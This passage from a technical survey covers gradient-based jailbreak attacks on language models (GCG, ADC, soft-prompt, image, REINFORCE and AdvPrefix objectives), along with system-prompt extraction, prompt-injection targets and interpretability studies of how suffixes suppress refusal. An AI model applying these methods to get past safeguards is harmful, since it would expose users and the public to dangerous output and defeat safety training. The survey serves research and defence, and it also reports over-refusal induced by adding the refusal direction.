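With $\eta = 1$ and gradient entries (1, −1, 0), the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) become about (0.15, 0.68, 0.17). The weights automatically stay positive and sum to one. Two extra terms in the loss control how concentrated they become, and the method keeps the best rounded string it finds. Biswas and colleagues prove that the basic update converges if the loss is smooth enough. Their proof doesn't cover the version they ran, which uses the Adam optimizer, and even if the mixture converges, the rounded string may not be good.

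The comparison covered five open chat models with 7 billion parameters each, using 200 requests per model and the same number of steps for every method. An attack counted as a success only if two AI judges both classified the answer as harmful. Averaged over the models, exponentiated gradient descent succeeded 41.6% of the time, GCG 35.8% and PGD 26.7%. Exponentiated gradient descent was also the fastest of these methods, and GCG was by far the slowest.

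The comparison with PGD is weaker than it looks. Geisler and colleagues had not released their code, so Biswas and colleagues wrote their own version and found that this version's rounding error stayed large despite the entropy projection. The printed algorithm could be the reason, if they followed it.

### Tightening the mixture as the loss falls

Adaptive dense-to-sparse optimization (ADC) ties the number of tokens in each mixture to the attack's progress. In *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024), Hu, Yu and colleagues found that the loss rose sharply when they rounded mixtures from an unrestricted search, because these mixtures spread their weight over many tokens. ADC therefore takes a gradient step with momentum, keeps only the $S$ largest weights at each position, and rescales them to sum to one:

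$$m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + \nabla L, \qquad p \leftarrow \mathrm{Top}_S(p - 10\,m), \qquad S = e^{k}$$

Here $m$ is a running total of past gradients, and $k$ is the number of target tokens that the model still predicts wrongly. With ten wrong tokens, $S$ is about 22,000, which hardly restricts a model with a vocabulary of 32,000. With three wrong tokens, $S$ is about 20. With one, it is 2.7, and ADC lets 14 of the 20 positions keep three tokens and the other six keep two. With none, $S$ is 1, so every position holds a real token.

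Hu and colleagues avoid the softmax because it makes the gradient for a token's score proportional to the token's weight. Once the weight is close to zero, the score barely changes, and the token is unlikely to return. Exponentiated gradient descent has a milder form of this problem. It changes weights by a percentage, so at the step size Biswas and colleagues used, a token whose weight has fallen to one in a million needs dozens of steps to recover. ADC can restore a token from a weight of exactly zero in a single step.

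The table compares ADC with GCG on 520 requests that a model would normally refuse and 574 exact strings. An AI classifier judged the answers to the requests. ADC ran 16 searches in parallel for up to 5,000 steps, using about 93% of GCG's maximum computation. ADC+ ran eight searches and then, if necessary, 100 steps of GCG, using 67% of that maximum.

| Model | Task | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
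| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refused request | 53.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Exact string | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | Refused request | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Exact string | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | Refused request | 98.1% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | Exact string | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

For requests to Llama-2, the average time was 20.6 minutes with GCG, 11.1 with ADC, and 8.2 with ADC+. ADC did worse than GCG only on exact strings for Llama-2, where adding 100 steps of token swaps more than doubled ADC's success rate. Hu and colleagues explain that ADC's large, fixed step size slows it down once the loss is low. Gradient descent on mixtures seems good at finding a promising region, and token swaps at refining the solution there. Methods that combine the two also lead a 2026 ranking of attacks.

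### Why relaxations looked weak in 2023

The 2023 test gave every method the same number of steps, but a GCG step takes far more compute. PEZ and GBDA, with 16 sequences each, each made about 8,000 forward and 8,000 backward passes, roughly a sixteenth of GCG's 256,000. ADC achieves its advantage with almost the same compute as GCG.

ADC's success also depended on its settings. Without momentum, it succeeded on only 4% of requests to Llama-2, little better than the methods of 2023. Momentum of 0.9 raised this to 94%. Fixing the number of tokens per position also lowered the success rate, to 29% for one token, 62% for two and 0% for three, compared with 96% for the adaptive rule. A researcher who tried only a few settings could easily have concluded that the whole approach didn't work.

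A larger budget and better tuning explain only part of the newer methods' advantage. Geisler and colleagues tuned GBDA carefully and gave it as much time as PGD, and it still succeeded less than half as often. The newer methods also handle rounding better, by letting tokens drop out of the mixture and testing real text throughout the search.

### Attacks that never return to tokens

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can skip rounding and feed it vectors that match no token. In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues append such vectors to a request and repeatedly apply the fast gradient sign method with its sign reversed, since the aim is to lower the loss:

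$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$$

The vectors can move any distance. On four open models with 7 billion parameters, at least 99.4% of requests succeeded at some point during the search, based on a check for refusal phrases. The first compliant opening appeared after nine steps on average. On Llama 2, only 68.5% of the answers at that point counted as successes, so part of the near-perfect score comes from having many tries.

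Rounding the vectors from this attack to the nearest tokens removes most of its power. When Biswas and colleagues did this, the attack's success rate was 19% on average and 6% on Llama 2. Rounding accounts for only part of the drop, because they also used stricter judges and counted one answer per request.

The attack doesn't work through an ordinary chat interface, which accepts text but not vectors. People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, so the attack mainly saves them effort. When Schwinn and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 2, fine-tuning reached a success rate of 88.8% after 50 steps. A single set of attack vectors, shared by all requests, matched that after 30 steps and used a quarter of the memory.

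The attack is a useful stress test for a developer about to release a model's weights. Every 20-token suffix corresponds to one choice of 20 vectors, so if no vectors worked, no suffix of that length would work either. If a model resists a strong search over vectors, that is good evidence that it will resist text attacks. The attack also takes little compute, which makes it practical to train models on such perturbations.

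A successful attack is harder to interpret, because free vectors can force almost any output. Fort's experiments had already shown this for small models. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) made Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models print 150 random characters with a single vector and more than 400 with ten. Getting Llama 2 to output facts about fictional writers took about three vectors on average, whether the model had never been trained on the facts, had learned them, or had gone through a procedure meant to remove them. An attack optimized to produce a specific answer therefore can't show that the model had learned that answer.

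This objection applies less to the experiment by Schwinn and colleagues, who asked a model trained to forget Harry Potter questions about the books. They optimized the attack only to produce an agreeable opening that didn't contain the answer. The model answered 3.6% of the questions without an attack. With the attack, the right answer appeared at least once for up to 30.9% of them, close to the original model's 34.5%. But sampling 100 ordinary answers to each question reached 27.8% without an attack, so most of the improvement may come from repeated guessing.

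### Images as a continuous input

Users of a closed chatbot can't submit vectors, but they can often upload images. An encoder turns the image into vectors that the rest of the network processes together with the text. The attacker uses gradient descent to find a change $\delta$ to the pixels that produces the desired output, usually with a limit $\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon$ so that people won't notice it. Image files store whole numbers, but rounding a pixel to the nearest of 256 brightness levels changes it by at most about 0.2% of the range. This is why, in 2023, Carlini and colleagues found image inputs much easier to attack than text.

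A closed model provides no gradients, so the attacker must use a substitute model or estimate useful changes from many queries. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur, 58 of 65 studies involved images or video, 36 assumed black-box access, and 16 assumed white-box access.

Attackers can also combine image and text inputs. *GhostPrompt* (2026) describes a method that alternates between changing an image and optimizing a text suffix with the Gumbel-softmax. Only the suffix has to be converted back to tokens, through the same rounding step as in GBDA.

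## What the attack optimises for

GCG and the relaxation methods can lower any loss that has a gradient, so the attacker first has to express a goal such as "the cooking bot explains chess" as a number. In most attacks, the attacker chooses some text in advance as a stand-in for the goal, then searches for a prompt that makes the model likely to write it. If the text is a poor match for the goal, the attack can fail even when the search is perfect.

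### The token-forcing loss

Zou and colleagues use the negative log probability of the chosen text. For a prompt $x$, including the suffix, and a target of $H$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_H$, this is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y_1, \dots, y_H \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the target is "Grass is blue", with one token per word. The table lists a made-up probability for each token, given the target tokens before it.

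| Target token | Probability before the attack | Loss | Probability after the attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 50% | 0.69 | 90% | 0.11 |
| is | 80% | 0.22 | 95% | 0.05 |
| blue | 1% | 4.61 | 80% | 0.22 |
| Whole target | 0.4% | 5.52 | 68.4% | 0.38 |

A low total loss can hide a single improbable token. For example, one suffix might give the first token of a ten-token target a probability of 2% and the other nine 99% each, for a loss of 4.00. Another might give all ten tokens 60% each, for a loss of 5.11. The first suffix has the lower loss, but if the model's most probable first token is "Sorry", software that always picks the most probable token will never start on the target. With the second suffix, the same software will print the whole target, because no competing token can have a probability above 40%.

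Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found this pattern on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some suffixes with a low total loss failed because the loss on the first token was still high, and the model opened with a refusal. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, do not reward raising a token's probability above 60%. In the example, this raises the first suffix's loss to 8.51 and leaves the second's at 5.11, which reverses their order. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) instead describes a loss that adds a large fixed penalty for every target token after the model's most probable answer diverges from the target.

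The plain loss is still a useful guide. Liao and Sun found that suffixes with a lower loss were more likely to work, and *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) reports lower average losses for successful attempts than for failed ones. But the loss does not reliably identify the best suffix. When Liao and Sun tried every candidate from a GCG search on Llama 2, rather than only the one with the lowest loss, success on 30 requests rose from 20% to 77%. Some of that gain must come from around 200,000 tries per request instead of one, which also gives the judges many more chances to make a mistake.

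### Why attackers force only the opening

Zou and colleagues try to get a refused answer by forcing only its first words. The target is "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. For the cooking bot, this might be "Sure, here is how chess works". The loss covers only this target. They hope that a model that has begun to comply will continue, since safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

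Forcing a whole answer would be much harder. Even a model that doesn't refuse rarely produces any particular text. If each token of a 300-token answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. The attacker also doesn't need a particular answer, since a request to explain chess, for example, has many good ones. A fixed answer would also tie the suffix to one request, while Zou and colleagues wanted a suffix that worked on many.

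If the attack forces only the word "Sure", the search could find a suffix that means "never mind, tell me a joke", which makes "Sure" likely but gets the attacker a joke. Restating the request in the target keeps the answer on topic. Carlini and colleagues had found that forcing the first word was enough in attacks through images, but Zou and colleagues point out that an image gives the attacker much more freedom to change the input.

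Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps can exceed 1,000 tokens, and an attacker who wants to force the answer would have to include all of them in the optimization. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) therefore places the affirmative target right after the marker that opens the reasoning.

### Agreement without an answer

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) tested how often the affirmative target leads to a useful answer. They ran GCG on four chat models with 50 requests and labelled 800 answers by hand, counting an answer as a success only if it was complete, realistic and on topic. On each model, about 90% of the attacks failed. Llama 2 mostly refused outright. Gemma 2 rarely refused, and usually began as the attacker wanted but then stopped short or wrote something useless. In one case, it read an ambiguous word in its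 harmless sense and gave gardening tips.

A better search would not have solved this. Attacks that reached a lower loss produced fewer refusals but more incomplete and useless answers, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues also wrote the affirmative opening into the model's answer, which amounts to a loss of zero, and let the model continue. The refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher.

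Thompson and Sklar saw Llama 2 and Phi-3 agree in the first sentence and refuse in the next. They think one cause is that the search often found suffixes containing part of the target text, which the model then copied. Copying reduced the loss to almost nothing without making the model any more likely to help. However, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that many GCG suffixes increase success even when the experimenter has already written the affirmative opening, so these suffixes must do more than produce that opening.

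The target's wording can also be unnatural for a particular model. Thompson and Sklar measured the probability that Llama-3-8B would begin its answer to a harmful request with "Here" ($4 \times 10^{-6}$) or "Sure" ($8 \times 10^{-15}$). The losses for this one token are 12.4 and 32.5, so an attack that targets "Sure" starts with a loss about 20 higher. When Zhu and colleagues replaced "Sure, here" with "Here", GCG reached lower losses on Llama 3 and succeeded more often.

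A lenient judge can hide all of this. Zhu and colleagues found that existing automatic judges put the success rate on Gemma 2 at up to nearly 40%, when the true figure was 10%. Zou and colleagues reported a 56% success rate for individual requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The rate was 13% in the newer test, which used a stricter standard and only highly harmful requests.

### Openings that suit the model

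Zhu and colleagues' AdvPrefix method keeps the token-forcing loss but changes the target. It generates many possible openings for each request and selects those that score well on two measures. The model should already assign the opening a fairly high probability, which makes the search easier, and it should usually continue with a complete and relevant response when its answer is made to begin with that opening.

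The method can also target several openings at once, with the loss $-\log \sum_k p(y^{(k)} \mid x)$. If one opening has a probability of 30% and another 40%, the loss is $-\ln 0.7$, or about 0.36. No single opening has to be likely as long as their total probability is high.

The table gives GCG's success rates for the affirmative target and for four selected openings, using suffixes of 20 and 40 tokens.

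| Model | Affirmative, 20 | Affirmative, 40 | AdvPrefix, 20 | AdvPrefix, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13% | 26% | 26% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13% | 16% | 54% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17% | 17% | 60% | 61% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 11% | 10% | 40% | 53% |

On the three newer models, doubling the suffix length hardly helped with the affirmative target, which again suggests that the target, rather than the search, was limiting the attack. Zhu and colleagues used the same AI judge to select the openings and to score the attacks, which could inflate the gains, but three other judges also found an improvement. They suspect that developers trained the newer models specifically against the usual "Sure, here is" opening, and that this training didn't carry over to other openings.

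### Rewards for whole answers

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* describes an objective with no fixed target. The attacker samples answers from the model, has a judge give each one a reward $R$ between 0 and 1, and looks for the prompt with the highest expected reward:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(y)]$$

For the cooking bot, the reward could be the judge's estimate of the probability that an answer explains chess. Answers consist of separate tokens, so the attacker can't pass a gradient back through them. REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, avoids this by weighting the gradient of each sampled answer's log probability by how much better that answer did than the others:

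$$\nabla_x \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big(R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j\Big)\, \nabla_x \log p(y_i \mid x)$$

If three answers have rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, their weights are +0.75, −0.45 and −0.30. The next step makes answers like the first more likely and answers like the other two less likely. The affirmative target is the special case in which the attacker always "samples" the same opening and gives it a reward of 1.

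At the start of an attack, nearly every sampled answer is a refusal, so the samples provide little to learn from. The method therefore adds the affirmative opening to the samples. It also keeps a successful answer once the model has produced one. On 200 requests, this objective raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B, and from 86% to 95% on Vicuna. With PGD, the success rate on Llama 2 rose only from 17% to 22%.

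The GCG experiments used the same judge for the reward and the final score, one of those that Zhu and colleagues had found too lenient on newer models. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers that the judge scores highly but that aren't useful. But with PGD, where a different judge provided the reward, success on Llama 3 rose from 57% to 69%.

The REINFORCE objective mattered most when GCG chose among its candidates. On Llama 3, proposing token swaps at random and selecting among them with the REINFORCE loss beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. This fits the earlier finding that GCG's gradient gives only a rough shortlist, and that its success comes mostly from testing the candidates exactly.

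Later methods extend the idea. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) chooses a new target every round from the model's own answers, and reports success on every request tried against 40 open models. *NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) optimises an answer against a safety classifier, then searches for a suffix that produces it. It reports 96.8% success after 100 steps, over 40 points more than earlier gradient attacks, though GCG normally runs for at least 500 steps. Some attacks still use fixed openings, including the one in *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), probably because fixed openings need no judge and the loss can be computed in a single run of the model.

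### Terms for fluent text

Optimised suffixes usually look like gibberish, which makes them easy to filter out. An attacker can counter this with a second loss term, the average negative log probability that a language model gives to the prompt's own tokens. The exponential of this average is the perplexity. A perplexity of 33 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 33 equally likely tokens.

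Thompson and Sklar found that the search exploited this term as well. Repeating a token many times makes the next repetition likely, so the search produced long repetitions with low perplexity. It also found nonsense that happened to have low perplexity under the attacked model. They therefore averaged the perplexity over several models and added a repetition penalty of $(c-1)^{1.5}$ for a token that appears $c$ times, which is 8 for five appearances and 27 for ten.

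With these terms and a longer prompt, Thompson and Sklar's attack succeeded on 96% of 520 requests to Llama-2-7B at a perplexity of 33. The prompts were still far from natural, but they read like rambling web text rather than random symbols. Thompson and Sklar also replaced most of the fixed target. After its first few tokens, they optimised the prompt to make the model imitate a copy of itself that they had fine-tuned to comply.

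### Other goals, same search

The search does not require the target to be an answer the model would normally refuse. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) mostly kept GCG unchanged and changed the target. In their simplest test, 256 attack tokens made Llama-2-7B-Chat reply with a fixed series of random numbers every time. They also made a car dealer's chatbot agree to a refund in every trial, although it had been instructed never to give one.

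To make a model reveal its hidden system message, researchers optimised one suffix over many different system messages, using each message as the target output. One such suffix recovered about 90% of the text of new messages on average. Other suffixes, optimised to produce the end-of-text token, made the model end the conversation at once. To get endless output, the researchers used "Hello There" repeated 24 times as the target. The model then drifted into gibberish, and its average answer grew from 128 tokens to 6,019.

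An attack on a classifier optimises for the wrong label. *FlipJev* (2026) describes a black-box search that needs no gradient and finds one suffix for a whole dataset. Across nine datasets, these suffixes changed 114 of 264 decisions on new documents, while a neutral note changed none.

Injected instructions need a more carefully chosen target, because the assistant has to carry out a particular action. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared two targets for GCG, the exact software command and a sentence in which the assistant agrees to the action. The sentence worked better in a small test, probably because commands are long and a single wrong symbol can break them. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, argue that general compliance is not enough for injection, because the assistant must use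 the right tool with the right details. This is compatible with the earlier result, since Hofer and colleagues' sentence states the specific action. Still, GCG succeeded in only 24% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, against 45% for a black-box method in which another language model writes and revises the injected text.

Attackers can also make a model reason for longer, to run up costs. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines three terms in one loss. The first makes the model more likely to produce the tokens in a long sample answer that depend most on the prompt, the second makes words such as "Wait" more likely, and the third makes the tokens that end the reasoning or the answer less likely. On school mathematics, a ten-token suffix, optimised separately for each problem, lengthened the reasoning of a small Llama-based model from 574 to 1,914 tokens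 and that of a Qwen-based model from 169 to 1,531.

Accuracy on the same 50 problems rose from 70% to 92% for the first model and from 82% to 88% for the second. Some of the "excessive" reasoning was apparently useful, at least for the Llama-based model.

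## What an optimised suffix does inside a safety-trained model

A GCG search returns a suffix and its loss, but doesn't show how the suffix works. To find out, researchers record a model's activations with and without the suffix, then change the activations and check whether the answer changes. Most of this work suggests that the suffix acts through the few template tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. Attention normally carries information about the request to these tokens, and a successful suffix displaces much of that information.

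### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for what distinguishes requests that a model refuses from requests that it answers. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens after the instruction. For every layer and every such position, they subtracted one average from the other:

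$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}} x \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}} x$$

This gives one candidate vector per layer and position. On separate instructions, they picked the vector that best prevented refusals when they removed it and best caused them when they added it, with little other effect on the model. That vector is the refusal direction. To remove it from an activation $x$, one subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along it, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1:

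$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^\top x)$$

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and averages (3, 1) on harmful instructions and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then $r$, the difference between the averages, is (2, 0). Removing the component along $r$ turns the activation (2.8, 0.5) into (0, 0.5), and adding $r$ turns (1.1, 0.5) into (3.1, 0.5).

Across 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the refusal direction from the activations at every layer and position largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. When asked for three health benefits of yoga with the direction added, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. Because the researchers changed only the activations, these results are evidence that the direction causes refusal.

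The refusal direction does not fully account for refusal, though. With its default system message, Llama-2-7B complied with only 22.6% of harmful requests after the direction was removed, compared with 79.9% without the message. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each, although adding any of them leads to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. It seems safest to treat the refusal direction as one of several effective ways to control refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses it, computing it for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B from refused and answered prompts and checking it by adding and removing it.

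Arditi and colleagues also tested how one optimised suffix affected the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each with no suffix, with the optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. With no suffix or a random one, the activations at the last template token pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With the optimised suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the harmful request to the optimised suffix, and contributed far less. These measurements show that attention and refusal changed together in one small model with one suffix.

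A separate study by Zou and colleagues had found that suffixes barely affect a model's internal representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be right if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, because a jailbreak can then suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and another for refusal at the template tokens after it.

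Suffixes also move other features. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), suffixes from Faster-GCG shifted several models' activations at the last template token towards features labelled "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure", among others. This result doesn't show whether the shifts help produce the harmful answer or merely accompany it.

### Why the first few tokens matter so much

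The template tokens come right before the first word of the answer, and safety training affects that word more than most others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow safety alignment. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

Starting an answer with the opening words of a refusal makes harmful output much less likely, even in a model without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal and let it continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal, once started, usually continues. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by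 changing only how its answers begin.

To see whether it does so in practice, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, token by token, on ready-made harmful answers. They measured the difference by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token $v$. If the chat model starts with "I" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, and the base model starts with them 10% and 90% of the time, the divergence is about 2.2. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

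Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that opens with refusals rarely produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no chance to penalize what would follow one. Once an attacker gets past the opening, the model behaves much like the base model. When the researchers started Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With the first 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

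They also trained the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer. They took 256 harmful instructions with harmful answers, cut many of the answers off after up to 100 tokens, and trained the model to switch to a refusal at that point. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
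| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, requests from the original GCG paper | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, the 330 harmful instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |

Deeper training nearly eliminated the attacks that supply the opening of the response, but GCG still succeeded between a quarter and a half as often as before. If suffixes worked only by forcing an opening, this training would probably have weakened them more. Depth may not explain all of GCG's decline either, because about half of the training examples were ordinary refusals from the first token.

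*ShallowDefend* (2026) repeats this diagnosis for today's models, citing Qi and colleagues. It also describes a training design that spreads the change over a passage in which the model first assesses the request.

### Cutting and restoring the path from the suffix

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif studied far more suffixes than Arditi and colleagues and intervened directly on the attention between tokens. They collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each optimised for a single request. These came from 300 searches, and many are intermediate versions from the same search. Combining them with 741 harmful requests gave nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.65 counted as a success.

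A suffix's universality is the share of requests it works on. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, although each was optimised on only one. The best worked on 20% to 60%.

Only attention moves information between token positions, so the researchers could test a path by blocking it. In 1,000 successful attacks, they set the attention scores between the suffix and a chosen group of later tokens to $-\infty$ in every layer, which makes the softmax weights zero. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the path to the template tokens before the answer. Blocking the suffix's direct path to the answer's tokens only occasionally made an attack fail.

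Blocking that path stops the model from starting with "Sure", which alone could make the attack fail. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the first word of the answer fixed, and nearly every attack still failed. Even when they supplied the full affirmative opening, blocking the path defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, so the information that reaches the template tokens still matters after the opening.

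They also ran the test in reverse. They took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failure and one success on the same request, and copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, leaving the failed prompt unchanged. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Also copying the outputs for the first few tokens of the answer made slightly more of them succeed.

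Together the two tests provide strong causal evidence that these attacks take effect at the template tokens. They provide less evidence about what the suffix puts there. The copied outputs combine information from the whole prompt, so the attack may have succeeded because of what the suffix added, because information about the request was missing, or both.

Other work helps explain the choice of tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that activations at the tokens that open the assistant's turn separate harmful from harmless text unusually well. Inserting these tokens again partway through a harmful answer gives a clearer signal than the activations at the last token the model wrote. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that safety also depends on which tokens certain attention heads attend to. Models stay safe when these heads are removed, but not when their attention is redirected.

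### The dominance score

To measure how far a suffix crowds out the rest of the prompt, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last template token into contributions from each earlier position. Let $Y_i$ be the contribution of position $i$, which is its value vector times its attention weight, after the layer's output table and summed over heads. Let $Y$ be the sum of all the $Y_i$. The dominance score of a group of tokens $T$ in one layer is

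$$D_T = \frac{\big(\sum_{i \in T} Y_i\big) \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0.5, −0.5) and everything else (0.5, −0.5). The total is (4, 0), and the scores are 12/16 = 0.75 for the suffix and 0.125 for each of the others. Scores always sum to one, and a group has a negative score if its contribution points against the total.

Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged the score over the upper half of the layers for 30 harmful requests with different kinds of suffix, including random words, pointless facts, style instructions, and handwritten jailbreaks that order the model to comply. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the others, and the request itself scored much lower when they were present. In one example, the request's influence began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix's influence became dominant after layer 15. The researchers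 call this hijacking.

The handwritten jailbreaks are an informative comparison. They can also succeed, but without such extreme scores, so hijacking is not something every jailbreak needs.

### Why some suffixes work on many requests

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the universality of 350 of the Gemma suffixes with their dominance scores at layer 20, averaged over requests. The rank correlation was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. The interval is probably too narrow, because many of the suffixes come from the same searches. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation at the best layer was 0.62. The link also held among attacks that the model had refused, so a high score is not simply a by-product of success.

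A moderate correlation leaves room for other causes, so the researchers tried both strengthening and weakening the hijacking. They first added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix, and measured whether the new suffixes worked on more requests. Then, as a mitigation, they took the attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens and shrank the 1% with the highest weights to a tenth of their size.

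| Model | Universality, plain GCG | Universality with the attention term | Attack success before mitigation | Attack success after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |

The attention term clearly helped on Gemma and Llama, but the gain on Qwen was about as large as the margin of error. This result is weaker evidence than blocking a path in a fixed prompt, because changing the loss leads the search to different suffixes, which may differ in more than hijacking.

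The mitigation cut attack success by more than half on every model. The initial success rate of 60% on every model is artificial, because the researchers built each test set from 60% successful attacks, 20% failed ones and 20% borderline ones. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point on a standard test of knowledge and by about one to two points on a test of helpful answers. All the suffixes predate the mitigation, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could search for suffixes that spread their influence over more, weaker connections.

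### What nonsense prompts contain

An optimised string might carry a meaning that people can't read, or it might push the activations towards the target output without carrying any meaning. Harmless targets are a good way to study this, because the string then has to reproduce the effect of an ordinary prompt.

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 of Vicuna's answers to each of 100 ordinary instructions, then used GCG to find, for each instruction, another prompt that made its answers likely. For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string of word fragments that contained "stars" and a misspelt "effect". Its divergence from the original prompt was 4.4, compared with 16.3 for a fluent question about how new stars form, which GPT-4 had written from the same answers.

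Across all 100 instructions, GCG came closer to the original than GPT-4 in 54% of cases when it started from arbitrary tokens, and in 92% when it started from GPT-4's suggestion. However, the measure favours GCG because it scores how closely a prompt reproduces the exact probabilities of particular answers, which GPT-4 wasn't optimising. A good paraphrase can therefore score badly.

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) used a variant of GCG to find 208 ten-token prompts, each of which made the base model Pythia-6.9B continue with one exact phrase. It then tested the effect of deleting, replacing and shuffling the tokens. About a fifth of the tokens could be deleted without changing the continuation, probably because a fixed-length search has to fill every slot.

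The last token could almost never be removed. It also led naturally into the continuation, since the pair it formed with the continuation's first token was about as common in the training text as pairs in normal writing. Most other pairs in the strings never occurred in the training text. Some of the other tokens were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada.

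That example is unusually clean. Only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In 59% of these, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one, which is hardly more than chance. Shuffling the tokens destroyed the effect even when the last token stayed in place, so the effect depends on the order of the tokens as well as which ones are present.

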